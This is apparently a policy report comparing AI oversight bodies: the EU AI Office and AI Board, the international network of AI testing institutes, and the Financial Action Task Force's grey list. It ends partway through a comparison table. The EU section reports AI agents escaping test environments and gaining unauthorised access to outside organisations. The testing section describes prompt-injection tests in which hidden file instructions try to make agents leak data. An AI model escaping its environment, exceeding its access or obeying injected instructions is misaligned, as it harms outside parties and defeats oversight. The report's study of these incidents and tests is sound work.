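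Another defence is that there isn't much to publish yet. A Semafor columnist compares frontier models to 1920s aeroplanes and thinks the government is still working out its standards rather than hiding them. This fits the leaked definitions, which sound unfinished. Models also improve so fast that a detailed rule written in June might have been out of date by December. Kessler made a broader case for discretion when he told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

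Speed is probably the best argument for the export letter. If a newly released model could help a foreign intelligence service break into American networks, a process with public notice and months of comments would be too slow. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". An emergency power can meet most of that test if the official who uses it must give reasons soon afterwards, but Lutnick gave the public very few.

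### What remains undisclosed

In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. That month, the nonprofit narrowed its request to the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the process, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse.

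On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on its AI framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of them. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 are messages, sent between late June and mid-September, telling AI labs which partners could have early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore already clearing partners a month before the framework was finished. The government argues that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security", and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim as of November 6.

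The public therefore still doesn't know what the framework requires, which companies have joined or which models it has covered. The government has also withheld the remaining record, a May 24 draft of an executive order on AI security that it cites for the framework's legal authority. The draft dates from nine days before Trump signed the order that disclaims any licensing requirement.

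## The EU's AI Office, AI Board and national authorities

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have to follow public rules in the European Union (EU). The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers every company that offers an AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this year's amendments to the text. The Act divides enforcement among several bodies, some with far more power than others.

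### Who supervises what

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises *general-purpose AI models*, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. Each of the 27 member states has its own regulators for most other AI, including software that screens job applicants. The AI Act calls these regulators market surveillance authorities because they check products already on sale. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

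The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and the member states, and helps national regulators apply the Act consistently.

| Body | What it supervises | Can give orders | Can fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | General-purpose models and some systems built on them | Yes | Yes, through the Commission |
| National authorities | Most other AI systems | Yes | Yes, under national rules |
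| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI used by EU institutions | Yes | Yes |
| AI Board | Nothing directly | No | No |

None of these bodies controls the budget of anyone it supervises.

### Powers over general-purpose models

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If these don't resolve its concerns, it can formally request documents and information.

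The AI Office can evaluate the model, after consulting the AI Board, if the documents aren't enough or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can commission independent evaluators and give them access to the source code. The US testing centre, CAISI, gets access to models by agreement, whereas the AI Office can demand it.

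The office can then require the developer to fix the problem or reduce the risk. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act words this as a request, but a developer that refuses risks a fine.

The AI Office builds the case for a fine, and the Commission formally imposes it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. This year's amendments did not change these limits. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

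The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Meta has not, so it has to find another way to show that it complies.

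### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

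The office titled each of its requests to model developers a "simple request". Under the EU's parallel rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. The requests to developers may work similarly, although the Act also allows a fine for ignoring a request about a model.

Two accidents during the summer made these requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. On September 11, a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

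In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes that report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the office wanted to know whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

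The Commission later asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission had apparently not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a recall. Four months is a short time for a case that will probably go to court, so this doesn't show that the office is unwilling to act. But it has mostly collected developers' reports of their own compliance. In November several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as how much computing power a developer used.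 The office has at least opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could report what a developer leaves out.

### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that this exemption covers the summer's accidents, because they happened during tests. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could fine a developer for poor safeguards on a finished product but not for letting an unreleased model hack another company.

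The exemption makes sense for ordinary research, since a university shouldn't need a regulator's permission to try out an idea, but it is harder to justify when a test can harm outsiders. The Commission might answer that once a developer offers a model in the EU, it has to manage that model's risks throughout the model's life, and that a laboratory accident shows how well it does so. This argument would be stronger if the model involved were already on sale. No court has settled the point, so a developer can reasonably doubt that a fine for such an accident would survive an appeal.

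### Few staff and a nervous Commission

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more people to handle enforcement, but those posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. This year's amendments require the EU to give the office "adequate resources", subject to the budget procedure. The office, which can fine a company hundreds of millions of euros, does not decide how many investigators it has.

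Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This seems sensible, because thirty-four people can't examine dozens of companies in depth and most of the danger probably comes from a handful of them.

The Commission's political leaders also have to be willing to impose a large fine on an American company. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A fine against OpenAI could easily provoke the same response, and the commissioners who would approve it also have to worry about trade with the United States.

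They also face pressure from the other side. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The AI Office has large penalties available, but as with the DNI's power to withhold funds, a company has to judge whether anyone will use them.

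### National authorities that are late

By August 2, 2025, each member state had to appoint at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test high-risk AI. Each state also had to name a single point of contact for the Commission and the other states.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing, and others had announced a choice but not put it into law. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list had contact points for only 8 of the 27 states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

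Other sources suggest better compliance. The law firm CMS writes in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that the states complied with the duty to notify their authorities. A total of 2,000 would average about 74 per state. The German regulator's page *Single Point of Contact* refers to published contact points "in the 27 Member States", which could mean that the list is now complete or could only be telling readers where to look.

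The accounts may be measuring different things. A government can tell the Commission that its existing product safety offices will handle AI even if parliament has not yet given them the power to do so. Germany, for example, still had only a draft law when CMS described its plans. The number of regulators with legal powers, staff and a working complaints process could therefore be much lower than either list suggests. No reliable current count seems to be public.

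In July 2026, EU lawmakers gave the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as one reason for postponing some of the Act's main duties, so they evidently thought the problem was continuing.

Staffing is even harder to judge. The Act requires states to give their regulators enough money and people with AI expertise, and to report on these resources every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, which can discuss them and make recommendations but cannot make a government hire anyone. There seems to be no public EU-wide figure for how many people work on AI in these authorities, and a list of 2,000 authorities is weak evidence that the Act can be enforced if most of them have nobody who can test a model.

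### Making a government comply

The European Commission can take a government to court for failing to appoint a market surveillance authority by the deadline. Its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* says the Commission may start an infringement procedure in such cases. The Commission does not appear to have announced one over this deadline.

The procedure begins with a letter of formal notice. Governments usually get two months to reply. They did in September, when the Commission wrote to nearly every member state about overdue laws on energy, pollution and human trafficking (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a formal opinion and waits again. It can go to the Court of Justice only after that, and a case there often takes well over a year.

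Winning that case would still not produce a fine. The Commission can ask for a fine the first time it goes to court only when a government is late in writing a directive into national law. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly, so the Commission would have to win once, wait to see whether the government had obeyed, and sue again for a fine if it had not. A case that began in early 2027 could easily last into the 2030s.

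The Commission can withhold money from a member state at the last stage of enforcement. When Poland refused to pay daily fines over its Turów coal mine, the Commission deducted them from Poland's EU funds, but it could do so only because a court had already ordered the payments. It has no general power to withhold a state's grants for failing to appoint an AI regulator.

Most governments probably comply long before this, since they don't want to lose in court and the letter gives ministers a reason to hurry. But the procedure has little effect on a government that has appointed a regulator with three employees, because the Commission would have to prove that three were too few.

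### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the AI Act. It was published on July 24, 2026, and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

It postponed the duties for *high-risk AI*, the Act's category for systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Developers of systems for purposes such as hiring or policing now have to comply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

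Lawmakers delayed the duties for practical reasons. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, as were many of the regulators, and a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But the delay also spared governments without a regulator any embarrassment when the duties took effect.

A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling it without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the system's design. A developer whose recruitment tool would fail the tests therefore has a good reason to release it in November 2027 rather than January 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

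The Omnibus also moved some supervision from member states to the AI Office. The office is now the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to August 2, 2026.

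If OpenAI sells a recruitment tool that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises OpenAI. If a French start-up builds a similar tool on OpenAI's model, the French authorities supervise the start-up and the AI Office supervises only the model. An employer that uses either tool still answers to its national regulator.

The Omnibus left several sensitive areas to the member states, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions.

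For the systems it now supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company delays. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, that would be about €2.7 million a day. The Act's rules on models contain no similar right to enter a developer's offices.

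A national regulator that suspects one of these systems of breaking the law now has to ask the AI Office to act. The office must reply within four months and can decline if it gives reasons. It can also recover the full cost of its enforcement work from companies that broke the rules, which could slightly reduce its dependence on the EU budget. Fines go into the EU's general budget.

### How other regulators overruled Ireland on WhatsApp

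Under European privacy law, a board of national regulators has much more power than the AI Board. The European Data Protection Board brings together the heads of the national privacy regulators. It does not control their budgets, but it can issue a decision that binds them when they disagree about a cross-border case.

Under this law, the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads the case. For WhatsApp, this was Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In December 2018, the Commission began investigating whether WhatsApp had properly told people how it used their data and shared that data with other Facebook companies.

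Two years later the Irish regulator sent its counterparts in other countries a draft decision proposing a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. Eight regulators, including those of France, Italy and the Netherlands, objected to parts of the draft. The two sides could not agree, so the dispute went to the board.

On July 28, 2021, the board ordered Ireland to change its decision and add further breaches to its findings, including a breach of the law's general principle of transparency. In setting the fine, Ireland had to consider the turnover of the whole Facebook group and count every breach rather than only the most serious. The board required a higher fine but left the amount to Ireland. It also cut WhatsApp's deadline for fixing the problems from six months to three.

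Ireland announced a fine of €225 million on September 2, between 4.5 and 7.5 times what it had first proposed. The breach of the transparency principle alone accounted for €90 million, more than the top of the original range.

The board achieved this without any power over Ireland's money. The law required the Irish regulator to follow the decision within a month, and refusing would have put Ireland in breach of EU law. The regulator later went to court over the board's orders to widen its investigations of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in January 2025.

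But the process was slow. Nearly three years passed between the start of the investigation and the fine, and WhatsApp then challenged the result in court. AI developers could release and retire several new models in that time.

### The AI Board has no such power

The AI Board can issue opinions and recommendations, but the Act does not let it overrule a national regulator or change a fine, and the Omnibus did not alter this. At its tenth meeting, on November 18, members heard presentations on industrial AI and compared their experience of supervising the market. They also endorsed rules for electing a chair to a two-year term, and the longer term may make the board better organised without giving it the power to issue orders.

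The Commission runs the closest equivalent to the WhatsApp procedure. If one country restricts an AI system and another objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction is justified. If it is, every member state has to take suitable action against the system. If it isn't, the first country has to withdraw the restriction. But the procedure begins only after a regulator has restricted something, so other countries can't use it to challenge a country that ignores a dangerous system.

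### National discretion or central enforcement

National regulators often know more about how people use a system than officials in Brussels do. A Spanish labour inspector can read Spanish job applicants' complaints and knows what local employers are allowed to ask. A banking regulator already understands credit scoring, and probably needs less training to check a credit-scoring AI than an AI specialist would need to learn about banks. If all of this work went to Brussels, 145 people would have to supervise every hospital, employer and police force that uses AI in 27 countries.

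The case for national control is particularly strong for police and courts, because governments answer to their own voters for how these institutions treat people. The risk is that a government will also be supervising itself, which US agencies have shown to be difficult.

The WhatsApp case is good evidence for more central enforcement. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many technology companies and benefits from their jobs and taxes. Its regulator may have read the law differently from the others, but its first proposal would have cost WhatsApp far less. If companies can choose their regulator by where they put an office, countries have a reason to be lenient. CMS also warns that so many authorities may apply the same rules in different ways, which would be expensive for a company that sells in all 27 countries.

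Expertise is another reason to centralize enforcement for the most capable models. Few people can evaluate these models, and if 27 countries competed to hire those people, most countries would probably end up with nobody. Developers also release essentially the same model everywhere, so centralizing loses little local knowledge. But the Commission's authority over models is exclusive, so if it goes easy on a developer, for example because it fears American tariffs, no national regulator can step in.

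Giving the AI Board the same power as the data protection board would be a reasonable compromise for other AI systems. National regulators would still decide first, and their counterparts in other countries could correct a decision that was too lenient. But this would do nothing about the countries that are late. The data protection board could raise WhatsApp's fine only because Ireland had a working regulator that had spent two years preparing a draft decision.

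## The network of AI safety institutes and the Financial Action Task Force

The European Data Protection Board could make Ireland raise WhatsApp's fine because EU law binds Ireland. No such law binds the United States, Japan and Kenya together, so an international AI body depends on what each member agrees to do. Members of the main such body, a network of government AI institutes, can ignore its work without consequence. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, has no power over national budgets either, but a country that falls short of its rules can lose a noticeable amount of foreign money.

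### What the institutes agreed to

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and NIST announced that the United States would be the first chair. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

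The International Network of AI Safety Institutes described itself in its mission statement (2024) as a "forum" for technical experts. It planned to work on research, testing, guidance and wider participation, and qualified each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement has no voting rule and does not require members to adopt shared results. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, suggested giving countries with established institutes "full decision-making powers", but the network does not appear to have done this.

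In practice, the network seems to work by consensus. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists practices that the members agreed on by early 2026, such as setting a clear objective before a test and reporting how uncertain the result is. It also lists questions they left open, including how much testers should reveal about their methods when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. When the members can't agree, each can carry on as before.

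### Three rounds of joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began by checking whether different institutes get the same results when they test the same model. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores each institute recorded on two standard tests. One is a set of primary-school maths problems. The other tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

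| Institute | Maths, first result (%) | Maths, after fixing the code (%) | Reading score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first maths score was 6.5 points below the American one, even though both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams compared their code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final number differently. Once they fixed these differences, the gap nearly disappeared.

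The reading scores differed by more than nine points because the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt, while the British team gave it only basic instructions. Both scores are valid, but the British one is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one to what someone could get with some effort. For a dangerous capability, the higher score is likely to matter more, because an attacker has a reason to make that effort.

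The second exercise, which the network reported in February 2025, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The questions covered privacy, crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to get around the models' safeguards. AI models graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades and found errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against taking the results as a sign that either model is "safe or appropriate for release".

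The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member except the United States, although the testers used cybersecurity software that CAISI had written. In the larger part of the exercise, Singapore gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud, for example by creating a fake identity. In others, a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to leak private data.

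The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. The AI graders disagreed with the human ones on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the grader. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it.

On tasks involving sensitive information, the smaller model scored eight points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results thinks the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, rather than safer, and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

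In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models on 119 hacking exercises and varied the settings one at a time. Most settings made little difference. Signs of faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one exercise, the model was told to use a file that did not exist. Four of the ten attempts failed for that reason, so a tester who missed the error would have underestimated what the model could do.

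The 2024 exercise is still the best evidence on how far laboratories differ, because Singapore ran the main fraud and data-leakage tests for everyone in the third exercise. Some members also work in smaller groups. For example, Korea and Singapore later tested data leaks in more realistic settings such as customer service, according to Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

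### Why a shared score is not enforcement

Suppose the members agreed that any model scoring 80 or more on the reading test needed extra safeguards. This would be a poor rule, but under it, based on the 2024 scores, Llama would need the safeguards in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore. A developer could take its model to the laboratory likely to give the most convenient score, and a government that disliked a result could blame the method. Common testing methods make both harder, and they spare smaller countries the cost of developing their own tests.

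This raises p, the chance of detecting a breach, in the condition for compliance. But the members have not agreed on what would count as a breach. Their first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), is for outside evaluators and covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out tests of agents, deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results, though the network says it may cover these later. The network's 2024 mission statement had included plans for shared approaches to interpreting tests. For now, two members could follow the guidance exactly, get the same score and draw opposite conclusions.

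Even if the members agreed on a threshold, someone would have to act when a model crossed it. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute, and four cities are competing to host it. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) argues that the location matters far less than what happens when the institute's researchers find a serious risk, which the German government has yet to decide.

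A member that already has legal powers could supply this missing part. The EU's code of practice for model developers requires evaluations that others can reproduce, and the network's guidance refers evaluators to that requirement. If the AI Office ever fined a developer over a poor evaluation, it could point to methods that the United States and Japan had also accepted, which would make the fine harder to dismiss as European protectionism. The fine would still come from the EU, and the network would have no say in it.

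### American and British priorities, and China

Doubts about the network's two leading members, the UK and the US, arose almost as soon as it began. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the UK seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to hand over their models for testing, and that the future of the US institute was in question. The UK has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

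The network's purpose has changed along with its name. The new name may just be more accurate, since the network was already mostly about measurement and its first joint test used school maths problems. But British officials now present shared testing mainly as a way to build trust so that more people will use AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network and use it to promote American values and counter "authoritarian influence".

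The network survived a change of US administration, and CAISI hosted its December 2025 meeting. Staying in is easy because the network requires little of its members. If members tried to penalize bad scores, many of the penalties would fall on American companies, and Washington would probably object.

China is not a member of the network and is unlikely to be invited, because the United States aims to counter authoritarian influence. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that relations are getting worse. The institutes can still download open Chinese models and test them without permission. But they are unlikely to get Chinese models before release or versions without safeguards, both of which CAISI can get from American developers. Chinese regulators also have little reason to accept scores from tests they did not help design.

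### How the Financial Action Task Force puts pressure on a country

The G7 countries and the European Commission set up FATF with eight other countries, and it promotes its rules worldwide, including in non-member countries. A government is supposed to pass laws against money laundering, make its banks check their customers, and prosecute offenders. Experts from other countries then review how well it does this, which FATF calls a mutual evaluation.

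If a review finds serious weaknesses, FATF may put the country on one of two public lists, which it updates every February, June and October. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to work with FATF on fixing the problems, and the black list is for those that have not cooperated. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) reports that FATF decides case by case after a lot of debate and often gives a country more time.

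FATF put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024, and Monaco had to carry out an action plan to get off it. In June 2026 FATF gave the reforms preliminary approval but still had to check them on site, according to Tanti (2026) in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*. Monaco was still on the list in mid-October, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). On October 30, FATF removed Monaco, Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

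FATF's grey list puts pressure on countries through banks and investors. FATF doesn't fine anybody, and being on the list doesn't legally restrict payments. But when a country is listed, a New York bank that handles dollar payments for a small bank there may have to check those payments more carefully. If the extra work costs more than the small bank pays in fees, the New York bank has a good reason to drop it. Investors may also use the list as a quick guide to how risky a country is.

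Banks have regulatory as well as commercial reasons to pay attention to FATF's lists. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) relays a notice from the US Treasury's financial crimes office telling American banks to consider FATF's position on listed countries when they review their obligations and policies. A bank that ignored the list and then handled dirty money would struggle to justify itself to its regulator. FATF asks more of governments when countries are on its black list. It wants them to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to have banks check business with Myanmar more closely.

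### What a listing costs

Economists have had trouble measuring the effect of the grey list because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which deter investors anyway. One earlier study found little effect on bank money in 38 tax havens, while another, using records from the SWIFT payment network, found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from the rest of the world.

In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kida and Paetzold studied quarterly data for 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They needed to separate the effect of a listing from dozens of other factors that move capital, such as American interest rates, a country's growth or its credit rating. Researchers rarely agree on which of these factors to include, so Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a machine-learning method that keeps the factors the data support and drops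 the rest.

They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the grey list. Direct investment fell by 3.0%, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows such as bank loans by 3.6%. (These add up to more than 7.6%, presumably because the paper estimated each of them separately.)

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller drop of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. The two papers do not necessarily contradict each other. Banks and investors often learn that a country is in trouble during the review, and some react before FATF publishes anything. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from that early reaction.

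For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, the IMF paper's estimate would mean about $1.9 billion less foreign money in a quarter. The newer estimate would mean $325 million to $650 million less, and even the lower figure is enough to worry a finance minister.

Both estimates have limits. Lasso can only account for measured factors, so a corruption scandal that both frightened investors and led to a listing could inflate the result. The IMF paper left out China because of its size and other unusual features. The paper's simpler analysis shows inflows falling sharply when a country is listed and then recovering, so the average may hide a short shock. The views in the paper are not necessarily the IMF's.

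Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40–70% of the lost money came back after a country left the list. A likely reason is that reopening a closed account takes a foreign bank time and money. FATF can announce that a country has reformed, but it can't make the banks return, just as CAISI can't lift an export control. The slow recovery gives countries a strong reason to stay off the list, but it also reduces the reward for reform once they are on it.

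Neither paper shows that listing reduces money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui say so. Some of the missing money may have moved into informal channels, where authorities find it harder to trace. The IMF paper looked for signs of this and found a slight increase, much too small to explain the whole fall in inflows.

### Who ends up on the list

In February 2021 the grey list had 19 entries, including Albania, Burkina Faso, Jamaica, Pakistan and Yemen. None of the countries that founded FATF and wrote its first rules was on it, although the Cayman Islands, a British territory, was. The newer study found that the drop in inflows was mostly in emerging and developing economies, which can least afford it.

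Lagarda and Verastegui also describe research by critics of the system. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, in which they bear the economic costs but make little real improvement. De Koker and colleagues link listing to less development aid and less lending from international institutions. If that is right, a listed country can lose money it might have used to hire investigators. US agencies foresee the same problem when they hesitate to cut off grants.

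FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and poor countries often have weaker controls. Leaving them off the list out of sympathy would give criminals safe places to send money. FATF has also listed richer places, including Monaco and Bulgaria. This answers part of the complaint, but it doesn't show that FATF would treat a large founding member the same way for the same failings.

FATF's fifth round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, still checks whether a country has the right laws but puts more weight than earlier rounds on whether its system works in practice. This should make superficial compliance harder, because a government can copy another country's law in a few months but can't build up a staff of experienced prosecutors that quickly. The change could also hurt poor countries, which may be able to pass the laws but not pay people to apply them.

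### Would a list work for AI?

An AI version of FATF's grey list would be more useful if it listed developers rather than countries. FATF lists countries because it wants governments to supervise their own banks. But very few countries have a company that builds frontier models, so a list of countries with weak AI laws might consist mostly of places where those laws hardly matter. A company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek could go on the list if it failed to show that it had met the baseline, and come off once inspectors had checked its fixes.

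A list also works only if its readers act on it. International payments pass through a fairly small number of large banks, which can be punished severely for handling illicit money. A company that buys an AI model usually faces no similar risk. A hospital or an insurer might avoid a listed developer for fear of being sued, and a cloud provider might refuse to host its models. But many customers would probably stay if the model was good and cheap, and a listing would not stop people from using open models they had already downloaded. Governments could give the list more influence by telling their own departments and regulated industries to take it into account, much as the US Treasury tells banks to consider the FATF's lists.

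Powerful states are the hardest to pressure with a list. Listing doesn't always work even against weaker countries. Iran and North Korea were on the black list in 2021 and are still there, and Myanmar has moved from the grey list to the black one. These countries were already cut off from much of the world's finance and may have felt they had little left to lose. The United States and China could ignore a list because too many others depend on them. A bank loses little by dropping a customer in Yemen, but a European company that relies on an American model would hurt itself by giving it up.

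Listed countries can also do business with each other. The SWIFT study found no sign that payments between grey-listed countries fell. If a Western-led body listed Chinese developers, their customers in countries outside that body might keep buying from them, and the list would mostly split the market in two.

Reviewers would also need to see enough to make a fair judgment. FATF's reviewers assess governments that want a good rating, and they can use records that a functioning system produces anyway, such as those of prosecutions and bank inspections. An AI reviewer would need access to models before release, to the developer's internal tests and perhaps to its security arrangements. Developers would worry about trade secrets, and governments about national security. The United States won't publish its own AI framework, so it seems very unlikely to open its files to foreign inspectors.

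Speed would be a problem even with full access. FATF's current round of evaluations will take nearly six years, which is tolerable for banking laws because they change slowly. If an AI review took as long as Monaco's, hardly anyone would still be using the models by the time it finished. Reviewers could examine the developer's testing process instead of each model, but they would then need a way to check that the developer had followed that process for later models.

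## How the cases compare and what they imply for AI coordination designs

Eleven coordinating bodies, from the US intelligence directors to the Financial Action Task Force, differ in their powers and results as follows.

| Body | Target | Budget power | Power to give orders | How it checks | Sanction | Backing | Best evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of Central Intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Weak outside the CIA | Weak outside the CIA | Agencies' own figures | None of its own | OMB or the White House, sometimes | Defense usually accepted budget decisions |
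| Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Decides budgets, can limit release of funds | Directives, mostly negotiated | Budget reviews, agencies' reports | Withholding funds, no known use as punishment | The President, unevenly | Shared vocabulary in analysis |
| Drug control office | Departments with drug programmes | Certifies requests, rarely uses its other controls | Over budget requests only | Budget requests, audited accounts | Refusing certification | OMB and the President, on appeal | Pentagon accepted just over half of an increase |
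| Homeland Security (cybersecurity) | Civilian agencies | None | Binding directives | Outside scans, some expert assessments, agencies' reports | None of its own | OMB | 87% of critical flaws fixed on time in the best year |
| OMB (AI rules) | Civilian agencies | Prepares budgets, releases funds | Binding memoranda | Agencies' own inventories | Restricting funds, no known use | The President | Veterans Affairs reported full compliance |
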